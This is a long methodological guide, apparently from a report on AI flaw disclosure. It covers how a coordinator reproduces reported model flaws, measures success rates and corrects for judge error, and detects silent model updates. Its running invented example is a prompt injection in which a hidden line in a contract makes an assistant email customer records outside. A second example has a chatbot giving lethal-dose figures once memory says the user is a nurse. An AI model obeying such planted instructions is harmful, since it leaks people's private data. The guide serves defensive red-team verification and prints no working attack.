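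A model's number format can change its text even on identical hardware. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on six small open models. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different text in the two formats, although repeated runs within one format were identical. The paper also notes that a company may run copies of the same model in different formats, depending on library defaults or an operator's choice. A customer cannot tell which copy answered.

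Commercial services show the same instability. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that GPT-4.1's token probabilities fluctuated when it was repeatedly sent the single letter "x" over two weeks. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns customers that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero, including when they reach Claude through another company's cloud.

Whether the flaw appears matters more to a coordinator than whether the text matches. When Du and colleagues had one model write short programs in both formats, the text was identical 26% of the time, but the programs agreed on passing or failing their tests 97.6% of the time. On mathematics problems, however, the same model's final answer changed between right and wrong for 19% of prompts. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 had a success rate close to 96% in each of three runs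 of the same task, though the results for some items varied.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these numerical effects directly on token probabilities. They were negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A flaw that depends on a token with a 3% probability should therefore keep roughly the same success rate under ordinary sampling, regardless of server load. Rounding explains why two transcripts differ, but probably not why a leak that occurred in 30% of the reporter's runs never appears in the coordinator's.

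With greedy decoding (temperature zero), if "Sorry" and "Sure" are almost equally likely, the reporter might see the flaw in every run when server load is light, while the coordinator never sees it when load is heavy. At temperature 1, both would see it in roughly half of their runs. A coordinator is therefore usually better off doing repeated runs at the settings ordinary users get than a single run at temperature zero. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend measuring accuracy with random sampling over several runs and reporting error bars.

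### Wording and format

A coordinator can control the prompt completely but can also easily change it by accident. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much difference formatting alone can make across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The prompts for each task differed only in details such as capital letters, spacing, and the punctuation between a label and its text. A person would read "Passage: … Answer: …" and "PASSAGE – … ANSWER – …" as the same question.

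One study sampled ten prompt formats for each task and compared the best with the worst. The median gap in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5, a commercial model available only through an API, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. A coordinator who tests a prompt on a second provider's model may therefore need to try several formats before concluding that the model is unaffected.

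These figures measure accuracy on models that are several generations old, so they don't show how often a changed comma would break a jailbreak on a current one. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, concludes that later ones need less careful prompting but can still be sensitive to phrasing, the order of turns, the requested output format and the available tools. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which paraphrasing prompts changed both the models' scores and which model scored highest.

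*When Stability Fails* (2026) gave language models the same gene-activity data under different prompts and asked them to pick the 20 most important genes. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning led to different selections, even when each prompt gave highly stable results over repeated runs. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in the instructions. Still, consistent results from one prompt don't mean that a paraphrase will give the same results. A coordinator who tidies up a reporter's wording could fail to reproduce, even once, a flaw that appeared in all 20 of the reporter's runs.

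The coordinator should therefore send the reporter's exact input before trying any variation. An email program or web form can replace quotation marks, remove line breaks or drop invisible characters, so asking for the prompt as a file is safer. The invented contract is also safer to get as a file, because copying its text into a new document could change where the hidden line falls in the text that reaches the model. Once the original input has reproduced the flaw, rewordings can help show how broad it is.

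If a model judges the results, the wording of its instructions can matter too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looked for features of 50 judging prompts that predicted how well different models agreed when using them. A strict output format seemed to help at first, but the effect did not hold up in further tests. Since there is no simple rule for writing a good judging prompt, the coordinator should also use the reporter's wording for the judge, at least for the first comparison.

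### The parts of a hosted product that users cannot see

The model is only one part of a chat product. Even when two people type the same words, the model can receive different input, or a different model can answer.

The **system prompt** is the clearest example. The provider may use it to tell the model how to handle medical questions, which tools to prefer or what the date is, and may give paying customers different instructions. A coordinator who calls the model through the API sends their own system prompt or none. Even if the reporter got the chatbot to print its instructions, the copy might be incomplete or invented.

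**Safety classifiers**, which filter requests and answers, can change the success rate even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model complies with a forbidden request in 30% of runs, and the chat product has a filter that catches nine out of ten of those answers. A user of the product sees the flaw in 3% of runs, while a customer whose API access lacks the filter sees it in 30%. Both figures are correct because the two people tested different systems.

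**Routing** decides which model answers. A product might send easy questions to a cheaper model and hard ones to a slower one, so adding one sentence to a prompt could change which model answers it. For example, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 comes with classifiers for cybersecurity requests, and that customers can choose to have refused requests sent automatically to another model, which for this category can be Claude Opus 4.8. A reporter with this option turned on might receive an answer from Opus 4.8 and report a flaw in Opus 5, while a coordinator without it would see only a refusal.

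When a refusal stops the model, the API response records that as the reason and gives the category of the refusal. A coordinator should therefore save the complete response, not just the text of the answer.

**Account history and memory** can add text to the model's input that neither the reporter nor the coordinator thinks of as part of the prompt. Many chat products can store facts about a user or draw on earlier conversations. A provider may also treat an account differently if its user has broken the rules before or passed an age check, or if the account belongs to a business. The reporter's account may have months of such history, while a coordinator's new test account has none.

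A coordinator who tests from the wrong region may be testing a different product. The available tools also vary. Anthropic does not offer its web fetch tool, which retrieves web pages, on Opus 5. It lists computer use, which lets the model operate a computer, for Opus 5 on its own API and on Google Cloud. If hidden text on a web page caused the reported flaw, a coordinator testing Opus 5 through the API would need another tool to fetch the page, and that tool might remove the hidden text before the model received it.

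### When a chat flaw does not appear through the API

A coordinator who tries to reproduce a chatbot's behaviour through the API faces all these differences at once. The API lets a script run the same prompt hundreds of times and save every response, but even the model's name may not match. OpenAI has listed names such as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" in its API alongside dated snapshots such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", so "GPT-5.2" in a report does not identify exactly which model to call. Models in the same family can also accept different options. A customer in the forum thread on GPT-5 found by trial that "gpt-5-chat-latest" accepted a temperature setting but rejected tools.

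Suppose a reporter asks a chatbot how much of a common medicine would kill an adult and gets a precise answer in 8 of 20 conversations. The coordinator sends the same question through the API 50 times and gets 50 refusals. The coordinator has changed at least the system prompt and the account, and possibly the model, so the refusals are weak evidence about the chat product and don't justify marking the report Invalid.

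The coordinator asks the reporter to try again with the product's memory switched off, and she gets 20 refusals. Her memory page contains the sentence "User is a nurse on a hospital ward", a detail she had mentioned months earlier. When the coordinator puts this sentence in the system prompt of the API request, the precise answer appears in 6 of 20 runs. The coordinator has now reproduced the flaw independently of the reporter, and the claim has a new condition that the model must have been told the user is a nurse.

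The coordinator also needs to know what triggered the answer to judge a dispute over policy. The provider may argue that nurses have good reasons to ask about dangerous doses and that the model behaved as intended, while the reporter may object that anyone can claim to be a nurse.

A flaw that a reporter found through the API may never appear in the chat product because a filter there blocks it. It still affects every company that builds on the API without such a filter, though perhaps not the chatbot's users. The coordinator should first test through the route in the report, then use other routes to find the cause or see who else is affected.

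The table shows who can control each source of variation. The entries for the provider apply only if it still has the model version in question and is willing to run the test.

| Cause | Can an outsider control it? | Can the provider control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | On some models; others reject or ignore the settings | Yes |
| The random draw | Only where the provider offers a seed; otherwise repeated runs can average it out | Yes, with a fixed seed and consistent rounding |
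| Thinking and effort level | Often through the API, less often in a chat product | Yes |
| Rounding, batching and hardware | No, except on an open model run on the outsider's own machines | Yes, at some cost in speed |
| Wording and format | Yes, with the reporter's original files | Yes, with the original files or its own logs |
| System prompt | Through the API, but the product's own prompt stays hidden | Yes |
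| Safety classifiers | Rarely | Yes, including switching them off for a test |
| Routing | Partly, by naming a snapshot through the API | Yes |
| Account history and memory | Partly, by clearing memory or using a new account | Largely, if it can recreate the state of the reporter's account |
| Region | Partly, with an account and connection in the right country | Yes |
| Tools | Partly; some exist only in certain products | Yes |

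## Running a reproduction test and reading the result

A coordinator can't remove all of this variation, but it can run the same input many times and measure how often the reported behaviour appears. In the invented case, the coordinator now has the reporter's files and settings and wants to check her count of 6 leaks in 20 runs.

### Rules to fix before the first run

The coordinator starts by writing down what will count as a success. The reporter's criterion, a message containing the record's reference number, leaves a few cases unclear. The assistant might send the customer's name without the number, or the message might arrive an hour late. The coordinator could count only messages that contain the number and arrive within 30 minutes, and list near misses separately. An analyst who decides these cases after seeing the results can unintentionally raise or lower the measured success rate.

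Written answers need more detailed rules, because a model often complies only in part. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated thousands of answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A 3 meant the answer gave some relevant information but had significant caveats or gaps, and ratings of 3 and above counted as harmful. The raters judged whether the model was willing to comply, so even instructions that wouldn't work could count as harmful. A coordinator might reasonably exclude such instructions, but that choice could change the success rate a great deal.

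Some answers stay ambiguous after careful review. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers and, after reconciling their disagreements, classed 108 as ambiguous or partial compliance. The study had deliberately picked many answers on which automatic judges disagreed, so an ordinary test should produce fewer. The coordinator still needs a rule for ambiguous answers, such as reporting the success rate both with and without them.

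Coordinators also have to set the number of runs in advance. Stopping at the first success tends to overstate how often the flaw appears, and giving up after a few failures will miss rare flaws. This coordinator plans 60 runs, which is enough to catch most flaws that appear at least 5% of the time. It also decides that a run ending in a network error counts as neither a success nor a failure. The analyst will replace any such run and record how often this happens.

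### The runs and their controls

The analyst uses the reporter's exact input, since even a small change in wording or format can alter the result. Each of the 60 runs uses the reporter's original contract, dummy record and request, with the same system prompt, tools and temperature. Each run starts in a new session. If the assistant had access to earlier runs, one result might influence the next, and the calculations below would no longer apply.

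Next, the analyst writes five reworded versions of the hidden line before testing any of them, runs each one 20 times, and reports each count separately. If only the original wording works, the flaw may be narrow and easy to block. If a new wording works better than the original, the coordinator has learned something about the model but hasn't confirmed the reporter's rate.

The analyst also needs harmless controls. One is the same contract without the hidden line. If the assistant emails the customer record anyway, the hidden line isn't the cause. In another, the hidden line contains a harmless instruction, such as ending the summary with an unusual word. If the word appears, the hidden text is reaching the model, and a lack of leaks means that the model or a filter resisted the harmful instruction. If the word never appears, the assistant's file reader may be removing the white text, and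 a lack of leaks is little evidence about the model.

Coordinators also need to compare a jailbreak with the plain forbidden request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. A jailbreak that works once in 50 tries may therefore be no better than sending the plain request 50 times. The 83% doesn't mean that the model was dangerous, because many of the 160 requests were barely harmful.

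Scattering the controls among the main runs is better than running them all at the end. Otherwise, if the service changes halfway through the test, the analyst could mistake that change for an effect of the hidden line.

For every run, the analyst saves the same details that the coordinator asked the reporter for, plus the label and who or what assigned it. The final report gives counts such as "4 of 60" rather than "6.7%", because readers need the number of runs to work out the uncertainty. A public note can include these counts, the criterion and a general description of the input so that readers can judge the risk, but it should never include working attack text. The provider can receive the file privately.

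### What the counts mean

Suppose that the first ten of the 60 runs produce no leaks. It would be tempting to conclude that the reporter was wrong. To see how strong this evidence is, let p be the true success rate, the share of runs that would leak in the long run. Each run fails to leak with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

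1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate is 30%, ten runs in a row will all fail to reproduce the flaw only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Ten failures would therefore cast doubt on the report, but the reporter estimated the 30% from 20 runs, and the true rate could be well below it.

A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the data. The simplest version is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. It works badly for small tests. With no successes in ten runs, for example, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the assistant can never leak.

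The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids this problem. It goes through the possible true rates and keeps each one that lies close enough to the observed rate, using the amount of random variation that the possible true rate would itself produce. A rate p stays in the interval if:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving this for p gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

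(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If many coordinators used this method on many flaws, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. For the reporter's 6 leaks in 20 runs, the interval is about 14.5% to 52%. If the true rate were 14.5%, ten runs in a row would produce no leaks about 21% of the time. Ten runs without a leak are therefore no reason to reject her report, and the analyst finishes the planned 60 runs, which produce 4 leaks.

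| Runs | Leaks | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter's 20 | 6 | 30% | 14.5% to 51.9% |
| The coordinator's first 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 27.8% |
| All 60 of the coordinator's | 4 | 6.7% | 2.6% to 15.9% |

The dummy record reached the outside mailbox four times in tests that the reporter didn't run, so the behaviour exists. It probably happens less often than she reported. The two intervals barely overlap, and if both sets of runs had the same true rate, six or more of the ten leaks would fall among her 20 runs only about 1.3% of the time.

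The cause of the difference is unknown. She may have submitted whichever of several wordings happened to work best, her account may have differed in some hidden way, or the provider may have changed the model since her test. The coordinator shouldn't pool the two tests and report 10 leaks in 80 runs, because if the conditions differed, the combined rate would describe neither test.

The same formula gives the number of runs a test needs. For a 95% chance of seeing a flaw at least once, (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

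| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 9 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 3% | 26% | 99 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

A coordinator who tries a prompt ten times will miss a flaw that appears in 5% of runs more often than not. Even after 60 failures in a row, the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 6%. It is accurate to record this result as "no successes in 60 runs under these conditions", but not to conclude that the original report is false.

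### When a model labels the results

A search for a reference number makes few mistakes. But if the flaw is dangerous medical advice, someone has to read every answer, and coordinators with hundreds of answers will often use another language model instead. That model will miss some dangerous answers and flag some harmless ones.

Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it flags by mistake. The rate it reports is a mixture of the two:

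observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Correcting for the judge's errors matters most when the flaw is rare. Suppose the judge flags 6% of answers, with a false positive rate of 4% and a true positive rate of 90%. The corrected rate is 0.02/0.86, or about 2.3%, so the raw figure is more than twice the corrected one. If the true rate were 30%, the same judge would flag 29.8% of answers, because the successes it missed would almost balance the harmless answers it flagged.

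Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Several recent papers apply it to model judges, including *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). To use it, the coordinator has people label a sample of answers and counts how often the judge disagrees with them. These counts are also uncertain, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this added uncertainty.

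Suppose the 6% came from 12 flagged answers in 200 runs, and the coordinator measured the judge's error rates on 100 harmless and 50 harmful answers. The formula from Lee and colleagues then gives an interval from 0% to about 8%, so the test can't rule out that the flaw never occurs. More runs alone won't solve this. In one of their examples, with a less accurate judge, the coordinator would need about 200 labelled answers to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even with unlimited test runs.

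With only 12 flagged answers, it is easier for a person to read them all. About eight are likely to be false alarms, but one real success is enough to show that the behaviour exists. The reader should also check a sample of the unflagged answers for successes the judge missed. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people labelled 500 answers without knowing which model had written them, which defence was in use or what the judge had decided. Coordinators could take the same precaution, since a reader who knows that the judge flagged an answer may be inclined to agree.

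The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the test as it did on the labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch has a larger effect when the true and false positive rates are close together, because the formula divides by the gap between them. If the rates were 55% and 45%, a one-percentage-point error in the false positive rate could shift the corrected result by about ten points.

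Such mismatches are common. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe answers (4.5%) from an assistant without memory, and 112 of 678 (16.5%) when the assistant could draw on stored memories. The judge in *SARSteer* missed only 3 of 186 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, often because it based its verdict on an alarming topic rather than on what the answer said about it. A coordinator should therefore measure a judge's errors on answers from the model and prompt in the report, rather than rely on published error rates.

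*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides the least encouraging evidence. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, collected 6,642 human labels, and compared them with the verdicts of four judge models built to detect harmful output. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. One judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time on another's.

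Using several judges together didn't solve the problem. For some kinds of requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Changing the confidence threshold for flagging an answer didn't help much either.

The judges probably did worse here than they would in an ordinary test, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged. This excluded the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. But the success rate is calculated from flagged answers, so these matter most to a coordinator. The study recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request and multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. If reviewers confirmed 4 of the 12 in the earlier example, the 6% would become 2%. This simpler correction gives a slightly low result because it ignores successes that the judge missed.

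A judge can also create a false difference between two providers. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two models have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. A coordinator who published those figures would wrongly call one company's model safer.

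### Many runs of one prompt are not many prompts

The coordinator's 60 runs all used the same contract. If the analyst repeated the test 6,000 times with that contract, the interval would narrow around its rate but would give no information about the rate for invoices, letters or even other contracts.

Suppose instead that the analyst puts hidden lines in ten different contracts, runs each one 20 times, and counts 20 leaks in 200 runs. The Wilson interval for 20 of 200 is about 7% to 15%. But if all 20 leaks came from one contract, the analyst has found one vulnerable contract in ten, for which the interval is about 2% to 40%. The narrower interval would be misleading because it is calculated as if the 200 runs had used 200 separate contracts. With a fixed number of runs, an analyst usually learns more about how general a flaw is by testing more inputs with fewer repeats of each.

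The inputs also have to represent the situation the claim is about. Longpre and Appel leave the coordinator to decide which prompts are relevant. For the leaking assistant, a fair sample might include contracts of different lengths from several industries. Ten copies of one contract with different names wouldn't add much.

The same mistake can distort comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each request, and the older one had a single try. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. When a reporter gives a success rate, the coordinator should ask whether it is the share of runs that succeeded or the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

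### Whether one success is enough

People who write about AI flaws disagree about whether a coordinator needs a rate. Cattell and colleagues argue that reports about machine-learning models must meet "statistical validity thresholds" because everyone expects these models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use unless it describes an easy way to get past the filter.

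The framework doesn't give a number for the threshold. It accepts a report based on a single sample, but lets the provider reject the report on statistical grounds or ask for more data. A provider could use this to dismiss a valid report, a risk the framework addresses by proposing independent adjudicators for such disputes.

A coordinator can use the provider's claimed error rate as the threshold. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, the documentation for a malware detector gives a false negative rate of 10%, meaning it misses one malicious file in ten. Suppose a customer finds that it missed 3 of 20. The interval is about 5% to 36%, which includes 10%, so the customer hasn't shown that the claim is wrong. If it missed 30 of 200, the observed rate would still be 15%, but the interval would be about 11% to 21% and the claim would look false. The files would have to be a fair sample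 of what the customer receives, because a test on only the hardest files wouldn't show whether the documented rate is wrong.

McGregor and colleagues also wanted evidence of systematic failures at DEF CON. They mention lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented, and ask whether this was expected from the chatbot's known failure rate or a sign of something deeper. Testers can only tell by measuring how often the failure occurs.

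Some behaviour, though, is unacceptable even once. Cattell and colleagues accept this themselves, since their range of possible flaws begins with rare "not-even-once" incidents. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt attacks that serve only as an "existence proof" from their criticism of success rates. The leaking assistant is such a case. Even if the true rate were 2.6%, the lower bound of the coordinator's interval, an attacker who sent the contract to 50 users would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one customer record.

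The two positions are easier to reconcile once the claim is precise. One verified success proves that a model can do something it must never do. To show that a model makes a known kind of mistake too often, the coordinator needs a rate and something to compare it with. In the invented case, the coordinator can mark the report Valid after the first confirmed leak and use the rate of 4 in 60 to decide how urgent it is.

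When only one run succeeds, the result depends more on the judge's accuracy. A judge with a 4% false positive rate has about a 91% chance of flagging at least one of 60 harmless answers. If a case depends on one answer, a person has to read that answer.

Companies that pay for reports set their own thresholds. OpenAI's safety bounty applies the 50% minimum only to prompt injections. For other harmful actions by an agent, it asks for "plausible and material harm" and gives no rate. ITPro describes a general requirement that issues be "consistently reproducible", which is harder to test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) instead tested whether a jailbreak was general. It offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the program's biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team that needed several prompts to get all ten answers.

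OpenAI's announcement of the 50% rule doesn't specify a number of runs, which can decide the outcome. A flaw with a true reproduction rate of 30% has a 51% chance of reproducing at least once in two runs, which would meet the threshold, but only a 15% chance of reproducing at least five times in ten. A flaw with a true rate of exactly 50% would fail the ten-run test 38% of the time. Before treating a bounty rejection under such a rule as evidence about the flaw, a coordinator should ask how many runs the company did.

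## Telling a changed model from a failed reproduction

In the invented case, the reporter saw 6 leaks in 20 runs, while the coordinator saw 4 in 60. The provider may have changed something between the reporter's test on 14 September and the coordinator's test a few weeks later, so both counts could be right. But if the coordinator explained every failed reproduction this way, it would never have grounds to doubt a report. It needs evidence that the system changed, and it has to collect some of that evidence before it knows whether the results will differ.

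### What can change behind the same name

A silent update is a change to a model, or the system around it, that the provider doesn't tell users about. The most obvious kind replaces the weights. The reporter had probably used an alias, so her script could send the same request a week later and reach a different model.

Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. A provider might add a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to ignore instructions it finds in files, which could stop the leak. Changes to the filters, routing, serving software or chips can also change the results, sometimes by accident.

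OpenAI's *Changelog* lists several such changes under unchanged model names. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. In February 2026, it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the serving software but not the weights. OpenAI announced both changes, but a coordinator who recorded only the model's name would have missed them. The September fix could easily matter to a report about instructions hidden in an image, because a model that reads images better may also read the hidden instructions better.

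### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

A coordinator can rule out a change in weights by calling a snapshot, a fixed version of the model with its own name. The three largest American providers offer something like this, on different terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name meant to stay fixed | gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | gemini-3.5-flash |
| A name that can move | chat-latest | claude-sonnet-4-5 | gemini-flash-latest |
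| When the second name moves | At regular updates, which the changelog records | When a newer dated version appears | At each new release, after two weeks' notice by email |
| Notice before retirement | At least 6 months for general models, 3 months for specialised variants, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | At least 60 days for public models | At least 2 weeks for previews; for stable models, an earliest possible date and later an exact one |

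Model names are a poor guide to whether the model behind them can change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, but the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation and now gives every updated version a new name. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page said that snapshots would keep behaviour consistent, but it listed only the undated name "gpt-6-astra". Google promises only that its stable models "usually don't change".

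Providers can change the model behind an alias often. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses, so a coordinator might choose it to test a flaw from the chat product. OpenAI updated the alias on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and the entries for these updates don't include a dated name for the new version. If the reporter used the alias on 14 September and the coordinator used it on 8 October, they would have tested different models. Google switched "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the day it released that model, according to a copy of its changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026).

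A snapshot fixes a model's weights, but Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change under the same model name. It says such an update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. A coordinator who calls the same snapshot twice can therefore claim to have tested the same weights, but not necessarily the same system.

Snapshots also expire. OpenAI reserves the right to retire a model with less notice than usual if safety or compliance requires it, which could apply to a model with a serious reported flaw. Google released a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 3 March 2026 and shut it down on 25 May, less than twelve weeks later, according to *Gemini deprecations*. Anthropic told customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A coordinator who received a report about that model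 in mid-September had about eleven weeks to test it.

Requests to a retired model usually fail, which makes the problem obvious. Google Cloud, for example, typically returns a 404 ("not found") error. But a company that resells access may redirect requests to another model instead. Databricks, which offers models from several providers, announced that it would redirect calls for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 19 November 2026. An analyst who ran an old script after that date would get answers from the newer model under the older one's name.

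A coordinator may also be able to test a retired model through a reseller. Databricks set 9 October 2026 as its retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4, almost four months after Anthropic removed the model from its API. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Before concluding that a test is impossible, the coordinator should check whether anyone still serves the model, though another company's filters and settings may differ from the original provider's.

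### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

A provider can change its own system without realising it. In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate faults in the computers and software that served the models. The models' names stayed the same throughout.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

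The other two faults came from deployments on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Others saw obvious errors in code. The other fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and sometimes made the software discard the most likely next token. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools on.

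These faults would have confused an outside coordinator. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 60 independent requests would have had a 38% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. A reporter could therefore have seen bad behaviour repeatedly while a coordinator saw none. A coordinator who tested through Amazon or Google would have been even less likely to encounter the faults. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults did not affect those platforms.

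Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, even though it had the weights, the servers and the logs. The early complaints looked like ordinary variation in user feedback. The company's standard tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change.

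*Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, announced on 12 September that the company had found the causes of the faults, more than five weeks after the first one began. If a coordinator had asked in mid-August whether anything had changed, Anthropic could have honestly but wrongly said no.

### Measuring whether a model has changed

Researchers have tried to detect such changes from outside since at least 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. In the first edition of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI was making its model worse.

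Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the model's behaviour had changed, but the tests showed little about its abilities. Every number in the prime test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was checking the numbers. The programs failed mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers hadn't removed these marks before running it. In a revised edition of the study that included composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version.

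A change in behaviour matters to a coordinator whatever it implies about the model's ability. The paper's most relevant result is therefore that a well-known jailbreak got GPT-4 to answer 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. A coordinator who tested a March report in June would have found a much weaker attack. The study shows how much a model can change in three months, but it doesn't show that the change was secret, because OpenAI had announced the June version and given it its own name.

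*Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), offers a more general method. It doesn't ask whether a model got better or worse at a task, only whether two sets of outputs could plausibly come from the same model. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. A coordinator could run one as follows:

1. On the day the report arrives, choose about 20 harmless prompts with many possible answers, and save ten answers to each.
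2. Later, send the same prompts with the same settings and save ten new answers to each.
3. Score how similar each pair of answers to the same prompt is. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers match.
4. Calculate the average similarity among the old answers, among the new answers, and between old and new.
5. Combine these averages into one number, D, which should be close to zero if nothing has changed:

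   D = (similarity among old) + (similarity among new) − 2 × (similarity between old and new)

6. Shuffle the "old" and "new" labels at random within each prompt, recalculate D, and repeat this 1,000 times. If only a handful of shuffles give a D as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

For example, a test might use only the prompt "Name a colour" and count two answers as similar only if they are identical. If the old answers were 8 "blue" and 2 "green", and the new ones are 3 "blue" and 7 "green", the average similarity is 0.64 among the old answers, 0.53 among the new ones, and 0.38 between the two groups, so D is about 0.42. About 7% of shuffles would give a D at least as large, so even this apparently clear shift could be due to chance. The test needs many prompts because a real change usually shifts the answers to several of them, while chance rarely does.

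Gao and colleagues tested their method on Meta's open Llama models, which they could run and alter themselves, for example by compressing or retraining them. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test typically detected an alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights. A coordinator can't download a closed model's weights for comparison, so it has to use its own saved outputs as the reference.

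The reporter may have unintentionally supplied a reference for comparison. In the invented case, she sent transcripts of all 20 runs, each with a summary of the same contract, and the coordinator can compare those summaries with the ones from its own 60 runs. A clear difference would mean that they had tested different systems, but it wouldn't show that the provider had made an update, because her account might have had different settings or memory all along.

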